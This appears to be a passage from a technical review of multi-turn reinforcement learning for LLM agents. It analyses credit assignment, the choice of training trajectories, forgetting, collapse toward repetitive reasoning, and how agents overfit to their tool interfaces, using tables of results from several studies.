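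The plain average and DERL both improved on GRPO much less on new kinds of task than on familiar ones. The plain average added 14 points in new rooms but less than 1 on new chores. In ScienceWorld, DERL solved 95.3% of new cases of familiar kinds of task but only 31.3% of new kinds of task.

Tests on new cases of familiar task types provide some further evidence. In VETTA's ScienceWorld tests, a 7B model succeeded on 38.1% of 1,819 held-out variations when trained with GRPO, 40.2% with GiGPO, 50.7% with Turn-PPO and 52.2% with VETTA. SWEET-RL's lead over whole-trajectory DPO on ColBench is evidence of the same kind.

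### Unseen environments

The experiments with GiGPO, Turn-PPO, ProxMO, DM-PRM and VETTA train a separate agent for each environment and test it there. None of them tests an agent trained in ALFWorld on WebShop, for example. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) includes agents trained with GiGPO but examines the effect of the harness. The losses Liu and colleagues found between environments all come from agents trained with GRPO, so these results can't show whether a different way of assigning credit would have prevented the losses.

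Repeating Xi and colleagues' experiment with GiGPO and Turn-PPO in place of GRPO would fill this gap. The comparison would ideally use agents with the same level of success in the training environment, because otherwise a method that only learns faster could seem to generalise better. If accidental habits cause much of the performance loss in other environments, agents trained with more precise credit should lose less. If the loss comes instead from habits that help earn reward during training, such as relying on a list of valid actions, more precise credit should make little difference and might even strengthen those habits.

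## The view that the training trajectories are at fault

Credit assignment determines how strongly training reinforces each turn, but training can only reinforce turns that the trajectories contain. These trajectories may be a weaker model's attempts, expert demonstrations or the agent's own attempts, and the choice greatly affects how well the agent does on new tasks. There is less evidence for unseen environments, and most of it comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model.

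### Learning from a weaker model

Zhou and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the 15,000 trajectories that the 8-billion-parameter model had produced on ColBench, their collaborative programming benchmark. The table gives the larger model's results on new tasks, in per cent.

| Method | Success rate | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 31.9 | 45.5 |
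| Multi-turn DPO | 41.8 | 56.7 |
| SWEET-RL | 45.6 | 60.2 |

Rejection fine-tuning made the 70B model slightly worse, although the method trains only on successful attempts. The same method and data had improved the 8B model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method forces the larger model to copy a weaker model's output word by word. With 1,000 test tasks, the drop of 3.1 points could be due to chance, but the gap of almost 10 points between rejection fine-tuning and DPO is too large to be explained that way.

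A weak agent's successful attempts can still be poor training examples. The 8B model solved fewer than a quarter of the test tasks, presumably the easier ones, where a few questions were enough. A model that imitates only these attempts may learn to stop asking questions too early on harder tasks.

Imitation has a fixed target. Its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the recorded attempts exactly, including their oversights, so a perfect imitator of the 8B model's successes would end up behaving much like the 8B model. DPO has no such target. For one pair of attempts, the gradient of its loss is

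$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau^l)\big]$$

where $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the summed log-probability of the agent's responses, and $m = \beta[D(\tau^w) - D(\tau^l)]$ measures how far training has already separated the successful attempt from the failed one. If both attempts open with the same clumsy question, its two terms are identical and cancel. The update then comes only from the places where the attempts differ, such as a question about an edge case that only the successful agent asked. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ also shrinks as training proceeds, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when $m$ reaches 3. Imitation keeps pulling until the words match.

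The cancellation is only partial when the two attempts use different wording, and a comparison can't reveal a strategy that neither attempt tried. SWEET-RL partly avoids these limits. Its conversation histories come from the 8B model, but the 70B model writes the candidate responses, so it never has to copy the weaker model's wording. This may account for some of SWEET-RL's 3.8-point lead over DPO, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to better credit assignment.

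### Expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. Liu and colleagues' Llama model almost never succeeded in ScienceWorld, even after extensive reinforcement learning, so they trained it to imitate expert demonstrations there before applying reinforcement learning. The data for this warm-up also included the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop, including failed ones, but nothing from Sokoban. The table compares how much later reinforcement learning changed scores in other environments, in percentage points.

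| Trained in | Tested in | Did the warm-up cover the test environment? | Change without warm-up | Change with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −15.0 | −4.9 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +1.5 | −4.3 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +0.3 | −5.1 |

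The warm-up reduced the performance loss in every environment it covered, but turned small gains into losses in the one it left out. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the model imitated its own unfiltered attempts, so expert skill can't explain the smaller losses there. Liu and colleagues conclude that mere exposure to an environment makes existing knowledge of it more durable.

The evidence for harm is weaker because it comes from drops of about 5 points in a single environment. The warm-up alone did not lower the Sokoban score, since the model scored 14.1 after the warm-up and before reinforcement learning, compared with 12.5 without the warm-up. If the effect is real, the warm-up did not remove the ability but made it easier to lose.

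Before any of these experiments, Liu and colleagues gave even the model without a warm-up 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, because the original Llama model scored close to zero there. The starting score of 34.4 therefore reflected a recently learned skill, which may have been unusually easy to overwrite. Xi and colleagues' Qwen models had no such preparation. This difference could explain part of the two studies' disagreement about WebShop, but not the fall in ALFWorld.

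### How many demonstrations?

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on text adventure games generated by TextWorld. The training games had two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest, and the harder test games had twice as many rooms, objects and steps.

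Each run had a budget of 1,000 units. A demonstration used 10 units, to reflect the cost of human work, and an attempt by the agent used 1. The model made one pass through the demonstrations and then trained with PPO. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Demonstrations | PPO attempts | Familiar size, after imitation | Familiar size, after PPO | Harder games, after imitation | Harder games, after PPO |
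|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 54 | – | 11 |
| 20 | 800 | 59 | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | 600 | 75 | 72 | 51 | 44 |
| 60 | 400 | 71 | 85 | 53 | 59 |
| 80 | 200 | 94 | 95 | 29 | 35 |
| 100 | 0 | 95 | – | 55 | – |

Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend 60 demonstrations and 400 attempts, which gave the best result on the harder games. Using the whole budget for demonstrations scored only 4 points lower on those games, and 10 points higher on games of the familiar size. They tested on 100 games, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. The dip to 29% with 80 demonstrations also suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. The best ratio would change if each demonstration took 5 or 50 units of the budget.

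It is much clearer that having some demonstrations helps. An agent trained on 5,000 attempts without demonstrations reached 88% on games of the familiar size but only 12% on the harder ones. Imitating 40 demonstrations gave 51% on the harder games before any reinforcement learning. Most of the ability came from the demonstrations, because PPO after imitation changed the score on harder games by 0, −7, +6 and +6 points in Wang and Ammanabrolu's table. They nevertheless describe reinforcement learning as essential for generalisation.

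In AppWorld, by contrast, imitating reference solutions made a 32-billion-parameter model much worse. The models' abilities before training may explain the difference. The small model had succeeded in only 17% of the easy TextWorld games and 1% of the harder ones, so it had few skills to lose and could learn basics such as which commands work. The AppWorld model already had a workable way of solving tasks, and imitation replaced it.

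Demonstrations from a different environment can be worse than no demonstrations. When Wang and Ammanabrolu had a model imitate 3,553 ALFWorld attempts before reinforcement learning in TextWorld, training quickly collapsed. The same happened when the model imitated TextWorld attempts before reinforcement learning in ALFWorld. They suspect that behaviours learned in the first environment conflicted with the rules of the second.

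Imitation also becomes riskier as tasks get longer. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ on each turn, and that a mistake takes it into situations no expert visited, where it fails on every remaining turn. Over a task of $T$ turns, it then fails on roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$ turns on average. At a 1% error rate, this is half a turn in a 10-turn task but about 12 turns in a 50-turn task. *PivotRL* (2026) cites a theoretical result of this kind as a reason to use demonstrations for reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Its method lets the model try its own action at selected turns of a demonstration, and rewards actions that do the same job as the expert's, even if they are worded differently.

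NVIDIA used this method in training Nemotron-3-Super, a much larger model than those above. During the reinforcement-learning stage, its score rose from 48.0 to 64.0 on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and from 12.9 to 61.3 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. That stage also included other training environments, so these gains don't show how much reusing demonstrations contributed.

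### Why the agent's own attempts should do less damage

On-policy training, in which a model learns from attempts it has just made, avoids the problem of copying someone else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that it also preserves more of the model's other abilities than imitation does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings for both imitation and GRPO. The GRPO models' scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as they improved on the new task, whereas the imitation models that reached similar performance lost much of their earlier ability.

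Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the model's behaviour moves. They measure the distance on the new task as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the trained one, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. In a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence, it explained 96%.

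A simple example shows why on-policy training keeps a model close to its original policy. Suppose a model chooses a wrong action 60% of the time, one correct action 30% of the time and another correct action 10% of the time. Keeping only its own successes leaves the two correct actions at 75% and 25%. Of all the policies that always succeed, this one is closest to the original, at a distance of $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ measured from the new policy to the old one. Imitating an expert who always takes the rarer correct action would increase that distance to $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$, with no gain in success. In the simplified classifier studied in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), fully correct demonstrations still cause forgetting because the model also fits their style.

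Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning uses fresh samples from the model being trained and learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effects of these two differences separately on the science questions. A model that learned only from its own fresh successes preserved its other abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO. A model trained offline by comparing correct answers with another model's incorrect ones forgot about as much as one trained by plain imitation. The comparisons that helped the 70B model on ColBench may therefore have done nothing to protect its other abilities, which Zhou and colleagues did not measure.

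Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference to forgetting in most cases, so the penalty was not the main protection. How recently the training answers were sampled mattered more. Models trained to imitate correct answers sampled once from the original model forgot more than models trained with GRPO, but drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

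This is a little puzzling, because a model's own correct answers should be the nearest possible target. A likely reason is that the model sees only a limited set of answers and learns those particular texts. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then performed worse on the new task.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the effects of the two kinds of training inside a 3-billion-parameter model. With on-policy reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. How much the model's outputs changed did not fully predict how much it forgot.

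It is also unclear how far these findings apply to agents. Most of the experiments used single-response tasks, a limitation that Xi and colleagues note in the wider literature on forgetting. Liu and colleagues trained agents on their own fresh attempts, with a penalty for drift, but one still lost more than half of its WebShop score after training in ALFWorld. This may be because both environments require a short command in a fixed format, so habits learned in one can easily interfere with performance in the other. Such habits have fewer chances to interfere in a general-knowledge quiz. Measuring Shenfeld and colleagues' distance in agents like these would show whether those that moved furthest also lost the most performance.

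### When the agent's attempts become repetitive

An agent that learns from its own attempts also creates its next training data, so a narrow habit can reinforce itself. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on simple games, including Sokoban, a slippery grid called FrozenLake, and a one-turn choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. Success often rose at first, then collapsed. A 3-billion-parameter model trained in WebShop did not collapse, perhaps because it started with a high success rate.

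In the choice game, the agent at first wrote varied reasoning about what the names of the options suggested, but later it repeated nearly the same text every time. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training makes a phrase more likely if it happens to accompany a reward, so the next batch contains more of that phrase and fewer alternatives. Once the attempts are nearly identical, comparing them provides little signal for further training.

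Some measurements changed before performance collapsed. In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread of rewards within each group of attempts fell sharply at step 40, while average reward collapsed only at step 90. A falling spread alone does not show that training is failing, because rewards also become uniform when an agent succeeds at nearly everything. Sudden changes in entropy, the randomness of the model's output, were another early sign. Once the size of the updates spiked, recovery was unlikely.

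The main remedy was to train only on starting situations where the agent's rewards varied most. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of situations delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it during the run. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Wang and colleagues also improved stability by loosening PPO's upper limit on updates and removing the penalty for drifting from the original model, which suggests that staying close to the original model and staying varied are separate problems.

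Two further experiments test generalisation more directly. In the first, Wang and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban with a fixed total number of attempts, divided among more or fewer starting positions. The table shows the percentage success rates on Sokoban itself, on Sokoban with different symbols (a changed interface) and on FrozenLake (an unseen environment).

| Attempts per starting position | Sokoban | Sokoban, new symbols | FrozenLake |
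|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| 16 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 12.5 |

Four attempts from each of many positions gave the best results outside the training game, while scores in the training game barely changed. Each figure comes from 256 test games, so the advantage of four attempts over 32 could be chance. The drop in FrozenLake with one or two attempts per position is more convincing. Using more varied positions seems to help only if there are still several attempts from each position to compare.

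The other experiment varied the number of updates made with each batch of attempts. Collecting new attempts before every update led to faster learning and better generalisation than reusing a batch for 5 or 10 updates. This fits the evidence from *Retaining by Doing* that fresh data matters.

### Reasoning that would fit any task

A year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a kind of collapse that entropy doesn't detect. An agent may write ten differently worded plans for a Sokoban puzzle, all so generic that they would fit any other puzzle. If $X$ is the situation and $Z$ the written reasoning, then

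$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is its variety within one situation, which ordinary entropy checks track. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation, and it can fall to zero while the reasoning within each situation remains varied. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues check how well the model's own probabilities match each piece of reasoning to the situation that produced it. With 64 situations, generic reasoning would be matched correctly 1.6% of the time.

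They trace the problem to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. If the advantage is the reward minus the group average, the part of the update that comes from the task satisfies

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

for some constant $C$, so it vanishes as the rewards become equal. The penalty for drift and the bonus for entropy still act, and they push in much the same way whatever the task. In a Sokoban experiment, Wang and colleagues trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, each on a different quarter of the tasks, ranked by how much rewards varied. The two copies with the most varied rewards reached 21.1% and 19.5% success, while the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%.

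Filtering out tasks with uniform rewards raised the same model's best Sokoban score with PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%. Its average over four tasks rose by 6.9 points, and models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained 4 to 6 points. Filtering can also discard useful data. In one FrozenLake experiment with GRPO, rewards varied by similar amounts in most tasks, and filtering lowered success by 5 points.

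Mutual information is a better warning sign than entropy, but still not very reliable. Its correlation with success across training runs was 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, keeping only the best and worst attempts at each Sokoban puzzle raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, even though the estimate of mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The main experiments tested agents in the environments where they trained, so the results don't show whether generic reasoning causes failures elsewhere.

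### Training with and without written reasoning

To test whether written reasoning helps in unseen environments, Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with agents that gave only commands during both training and testing. Each cell below gives the success rate with reasoning, followed by the rate without it.

| Trained in | Warm-up | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | No | – | 15.2 / 0.8 | 14.0 / 7.5 |
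| WebShop | No | 10.8 / 8.2 | – | 12.8 / 17.8 |
| Sokoban | No | 20.5 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 17.2 | – |
| ALFWorld | Yes | – | 30.5 / 1.0 | 9.8 / 6.5 |
| WebShop | Yes | 17.0 / 4.5 | – | 9.0 / 12.5 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 20.0 / 9.2 | 34.0 / 25.8 | – |
| ScienceWorld | Yes | 19.8 / 6.2 | 35.8 / 32.5 | 12.0 / 14.0 |

Without reasoning, 11 of these 15 scores were lower and four were higher. Three of the four rises were in Sokoban. (Liu and colleagues also summarise some of the losses as falls of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate, so the raw scores are the safer guide.)

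Agents did not need reasoning to learn their training environment. When tested there, the ALFWorld agent that had no warm-up reached 77.0% without reasoning and 73.0% with it, and the Sokoban agent that had a warm-up reached 74.8% without reasoning and 49.8% with it. Liu and colleagues infer that agents without reasoning learn shortcuts that work only in the training environment, and that having to write out the reasoning makes such shortcuts less likely.

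The comparison lacks the score of an untrained model that writes no reasoning. After a warm-up, all the ALFWorld scores without reasoning lie between 4.5 and 9.2, and the model might have scored that low before reinforcement learning. The WebShop scores are more informative. After a warm-up, agents that wrote no reasoning still succeeded in WebShop 25.8% of the time if they had trained in Sokoban and 32.5% if they had trained in ScienceWorld, but only 1.0% of the time if they had trained in ALFWorld. Missing reasoning can't explain that drop by itself, so training in ALFWorld without reasoning must have done specific damage.

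*RAGEN* found no such benefit from reasoning in its small model. After training on Sokoban, agents scored 19.9% with reasoning and 19.5% without it in FrozenLake. On Sokoban with new symbols, they scored 18.8% with reasoning and 26.2% without it. The reasoning in that experiment shrank from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 training steps. Reasoning may help in a new environment only while it still responds to the situation, which would reconcile the two results. Researchers could test this by measuring the mutual information of Liu and colleagues' agents in WebShop, before and after training in ALFWorld.

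## The view that agents learn the interface instead of the task

Liu and colleagues suspect that agents trained without written reasoning learn shortcuts that work only in the training environment. Many of these shortcuts could involve the interface. Tool names, observation formats and prompt hints usually stay the same throughout training, so an agent can memorise them instead of reading them and still earn full reward. Memorising them does no harm on new tasks in the same environment, but the agent can fail as soon as a tool is renamed. Small models do come to depend on their training interface, sometimes severely, but it is less clear how much of the drop in performance in unseen environments this explains.

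### The list of valid actions in BabyAI

Xi and colleagues' 7B model scored lower on WebShop after training on BabyAI. They blamed the drop on a habit of relying on BabyAI's lists of valid actions. An agent that has only picked from a list may not have learned to work out which actions are possible. But WebShop's pages also show the buttons an agent can click, so the agent still had options to choose from.

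Two Stanford students tested this explanation in a course project. They trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on BabyAI with GRPO, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of the command format. The BabyAI score rose from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and to 0.323 without it. In ALFWorld, both agents scored 0.013, the same as the untrained model. When the students removed the list in BabyAI, the score of the agent trained with it fell to 0.273, while the untrained model's score fell further, to 0.188. Adding a similar list to ALFWorld did not help either agent.

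The students conclude that the list does not cause the poor transfer, but their evidence is too weak to settle the question. A score of 0.013 on 80 games is a single success, so the ALFWorld results could hardly have shown any harm from training. They trained each version only once, the gains in BabyAI were small, and they tested neither the 7B model nor WebShop, where the large loss occurred. The drop after removing the list is more informative, because if the trained agent depended strongly on the list, its score should have dropped more than the untrained model's.

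### Renamed and merged tools in ALFWorld

Kim, Choi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They turned ALFWorld's commands into tool calls and trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models under three harnesses that give the agent different amounts of information:

- The sparse harness describes each tool in one line, such as "Move to a receptacle", and adds no hints to the observations.
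- The medium harness also names, at every turn, the tools that can work in the current situation.
- The rich harness does the same, but also states what the agent is carrying and explains when each tool works and what it is for.

Most training research on ALFWorld gives the agent even more help than the rich harness does, by listing every complete command that would work at each turn.

The tools came in three versions. The table shows how an agent goes to a drawer in each.

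| Version | Tools | Call |
|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | 13 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| v1.1 | 13, renamed | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| v2.0 | 5, renamed and merged | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

All agents trained with v1.0. In the tests, the prompt described the current tools, and the list of valid tools used their current names. A call in an outdated form returned only an error message. The chores, the rooms and the effects of the actions stayed the same. The table gives the 7B model's percentage success rates on the 274 test tasks. GiGPO is the method that gives individual turns extra credit.

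| Training | Harness | v1.0 | v1.1 | v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Medium | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Medium | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Medium | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

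The untrained model did better with v2.0 than with v1.0 under every harness, so the merged tools were not harder to use in themselves, and the drops must come from what the agents learned. The clearest case is the GRPO agent with the sparse harness, which fell from 55.6% to 2.7%, well below the untrained model. Changing only the names did little harm to the 7B agents. The 3B model was more fragile, and its GRPO agent with the sparse harness fell from 56.0% to 19.7%.

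Richer harnesses seem to protect against the change to v2.0, but part of their advantage comes from the extra information itself, which also helps an untrained model. A fairer measure is how much training added to the untrained model's score under the same harness and tools. Under v2.0, GiGPO training added 20 points with the sparse harness, 11 with the medium one and 34 with the rich one. For the 3B model, the gain rose with each richer harness, from 25 to 51 to 56 points. The averages appear to come from repeated evaluations of one trained agent, so the low figure for the medium harness may reflect chance in a single training run.

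GiGPO assigns credit more precisely than GRPO, and its agents scored higher under v2.0 in five of the six combinations of model size and harness. More precise credit therefore did not generally make agents more dependent on the old interface, but it did not prevent large drops in performance either.

Kim and colleagues examined the calls that the 7B GiGPO agents made under v2.0. The format was invalid in 81.2% of calls with the sparse harness and 75.1% with the medium harness. The agents often invented calls found in neither version, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")` and `goto_dresser()`. They evidently still meant to walk to the right kind of place but did not look up how to do it. With the rich harness, 95.7% of calls had a valid format, but about a third of those still failed because the action was impossible at the time, such as taking something from a closed drawer.

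### Why a list can help in one case and harm in another

Kim and colleagues' results leave open whether the list in BabyAI made the agent worse in other environments, as Xi and colleagues propose. Adding a list of valid tools raised the GRPO agent's score under v2.0 from 2.7% to 63.6%, but in this ALFWorld experiment the list was still there at test time and contained the new names, so even an agent that relied on it completely would do well. The BabyAI agent lost its list when it moved to another environment. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because they never took the list away from agents that had trained with it.

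A list that changes from turn to turn may also train the agent to read its instructions. With the sparse harness, the tool descriptions are the same in every training task, so the agent can memorise the commands and ignore the descriptions. If some of the information changes at every turn, the agent keeps benefiting from reading it. An agent that reads its instructions can then find out about new tools.

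A further test supports this account. Kim and colleagues gave the rich harness, at test time, to the 7B GRPO agent that had trained with the sparse one. Its success rate went from 55.6% to 55.4%, although the same information had raised the untrained model's score from 7.4% to 29.0%. The agent still failed every chore that involved examining an object under a lamp, even though the added text explained that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes the task. An agent that trained with this text from the start succeeded at 86.0% of these chores.

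More training can partly restore the habit of reading. The 3B GiGPO agent trained with the sparse harness scored 67.6% when it first received the rich one. After 100 more training steps, a fifth of the original training, it scored 75.9%. An agent that had the rich harness throughout scored 82.1%.

However, a current list of available actions is not enough. The 7B GiGPO agent had one and still scored only 37.8% under v2.0. Kim and colleagues tested a 3B model in WebShop by replacing the general click tool with five specialised ones, including one for choosing a product option. They compared two versions of the harness, which both showed the available actions and differed only in whether a line stated which options the agent had already selected. Without that line, the change of tools cut the GiGPO agent's success rate from 54.7% to 33.5% and lengthened its average attempt from 5.0 to 10.6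 turns. With the line, success fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%.

The harness may also affect how well an agent copes with new kinds of task. Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model only on chores with two objects and tested it on the other five kinds. After GRPO training, it succeeded at 0.9% of heating chores with the sparse harness and 29.1% with the rich one. The second figure is below the 35.9% that the untrained model achieved with the rich harness, though Kim and colleagues treat the difference between harnesses as better transfer. The evidence is stronger for GiGPO training, which raised success with the rich harness from 35.9% to 56.4% at heating and from 24.6% to 51.4% at cooling.

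### Imitation and old tool names

Supervised fine-tuning might make agents even more dependent on the interface, since it rewards the exact words of the recorded calls. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 16 environments by replacing the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols, while keeping a description of what each action did. The next table shows some of the scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts.

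| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop | After | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| ScienceWorld | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| ScienceWorld | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| ALFWorld | Before | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| ALFWorld | After | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |

In WebShop, most of what the model learned did not depend on the names. In ScienceWorld, more than half of the gain disappeared when the names changed. In ALFWorld, training lowered the score by more than 10 points with new names, but a standard test would have shown only the 5-point improvement with the original names.

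Some agents kept using old command names after the environment had rejected them. When Gu and colleagues changed "click" to "press" in WebShop, an imitation-trained agent kept issuing "click" commands, although the environment listed the valid actions. In ALFWorld, another agent kept writing "go to" after the command had become "navigate to". Untrained models almost never made such mistakes.

Larger models can have the same problem. AgentLM-70B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained by imitation, scored 50.2 in WebShop, but only 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. Llama 2 is an old model, and the much smaller Qwen3 model lost only a few points in the same environment, so these results are weak evidence about current large models.

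Gu and colleagues also gave each action two names that both worked, the one from training and a synonym, and counted how often an agent chose each. Their measure of reliance on the old interface is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\frac{n_k^{\text{old}} + 1}{n_k^{\text{new}} + 1}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks and $n_k^{\text{old}}$ and $n_k^{\text{new}}$ count the uses of the two names in task $k$. A value of 1 means no overall preference. In ALFWorld, the untrained models scored about 1 and AgentLM-70B scored 9.9. In WebShop, AgentLM-70B scored 0.93, which suggests no reliance at all, even though renaming had reduced its success there almost to zero. The measure can also be close to 1 if an agent makes few valid calls of either kind, so it is safest to use it together with the scores under new names.

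An agent's dependence on the original names can also change during training. Over eight passes through the data, the Qwen3 model at first got better at database tasks with the original names and worse with new ones, but its performance with the new names later recovered. A developer who stops training at the first good score could therefore end up with an agent that is unusually sensitive to name changes.

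### Does reinforcement learning help agents read what tools do?

Gu and colleagues did not train any agents by reinforcement learning. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the direct comparison in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, the study in which an agent kept almost all of its accuracy on a new subject. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model by imitation and by GRPO on simple place searches and calculations. They used 6,050 training samples and 880 test samples, and none of the changes in the tests appeared during training.

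| Change at test time | Agent trained by imitation | Agent trained by GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The label "arguments" in each call becomes "args" | Little loss | Little loss |
| Random codes replace the tool names | Many wrong calls | Fewer wrong calls |
| A tool's reply tells the agent to use another tool | Continues as if the call had worked | Switches to the other tool |
| Two tools must run in the opposite order | Large loss | Large loss |
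| A necessary tool fails and has no substitute | Ignores the error and invents an answer | Notices the error, then invents an answer |

Lv and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches an agent to disregard replies, because in clean demonstrations every reply confirms that the plan is working. An agent that learns from its own attempts runs into errors and gets less reward if it ignores them. But both agents became less able to handle several of the changes as training continued. The GRPO agent also learned to always give an answer, because every task in its training environment had a solution.

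At least in this simple environment, the GRPO agent seems to have depended more on a fixed sequence of steps than on familiar names. It did well when the requests, tools and replies all moved to another subject, but badly when only the order of two tools changed. The prompt stated the new order, yet both agents often acted as if the old one still applied.

The drop to 2.7% in ALFWorld shows that reinforcement learning does not always lead agents to read about their tools. Lv and colleagues used simpler tasks and replaced names with random codes, while v2.0 also merged several tools into one. An agent that copes with a new name may still fail when a familiar action becomes a setting of another tool.

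### How a harness shapes an agent's preferences

Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, give a mathematical account of what an agent learns from its harness. They assume a common training goal, which is to earn reward without moving too far from a reference model. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, define the score

$$F(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

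where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking the action and then continuing in the best possible way, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$\tau \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(b \mid s)} = F(s,a) - F(s,b)$$

for any two actions $a$ and $b$. The probabilities of a perfectly trained agent therefore reveal how much better one action was than another under its training harness. The harness affects these differences because it determines what each action leads to.

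Suppose an agent has filled in a form and can either submit it or check it first. Its harness tests every submission and allows a second try, so submitting is worth 0.9. Checking is worth 0.8 because it uses a turn. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the reference model has no preference, the log-odds of submitting are $(0.9 - 0.8)/0.1 = 1$, and the best policy submits without checking 73% of the time.

If the agent is moved to a harness without the automatic test, submitting immediately is worth only 0.5, while checking is still worth 0.8. The best policy would check about 95% of the time, but an agent with its old preferences would still submit immediately 73% of the time. It would act as if the automatic test were still there, although nothing in its weights can perform that test.

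The agent can also fail when the best action has not changed. Mu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on simple web tasks from MiniWoB++. The tasks had few enough actions that the best policy could be calculated exactly. Each observation contained several labelled fields, including the instruction and the state of the page, and a menu gave each action a short code. They then changed the presentation without changing the contents or the effects of the actions.

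| Presentation | Situations where the model's top choice changed (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0 | 19.2 |
| Menu shown as a list | 9.2 | 86.0 |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7 | 57.1 |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0 | 68.2 |
| Action codes shuffled | 25.3 | 67.6 |

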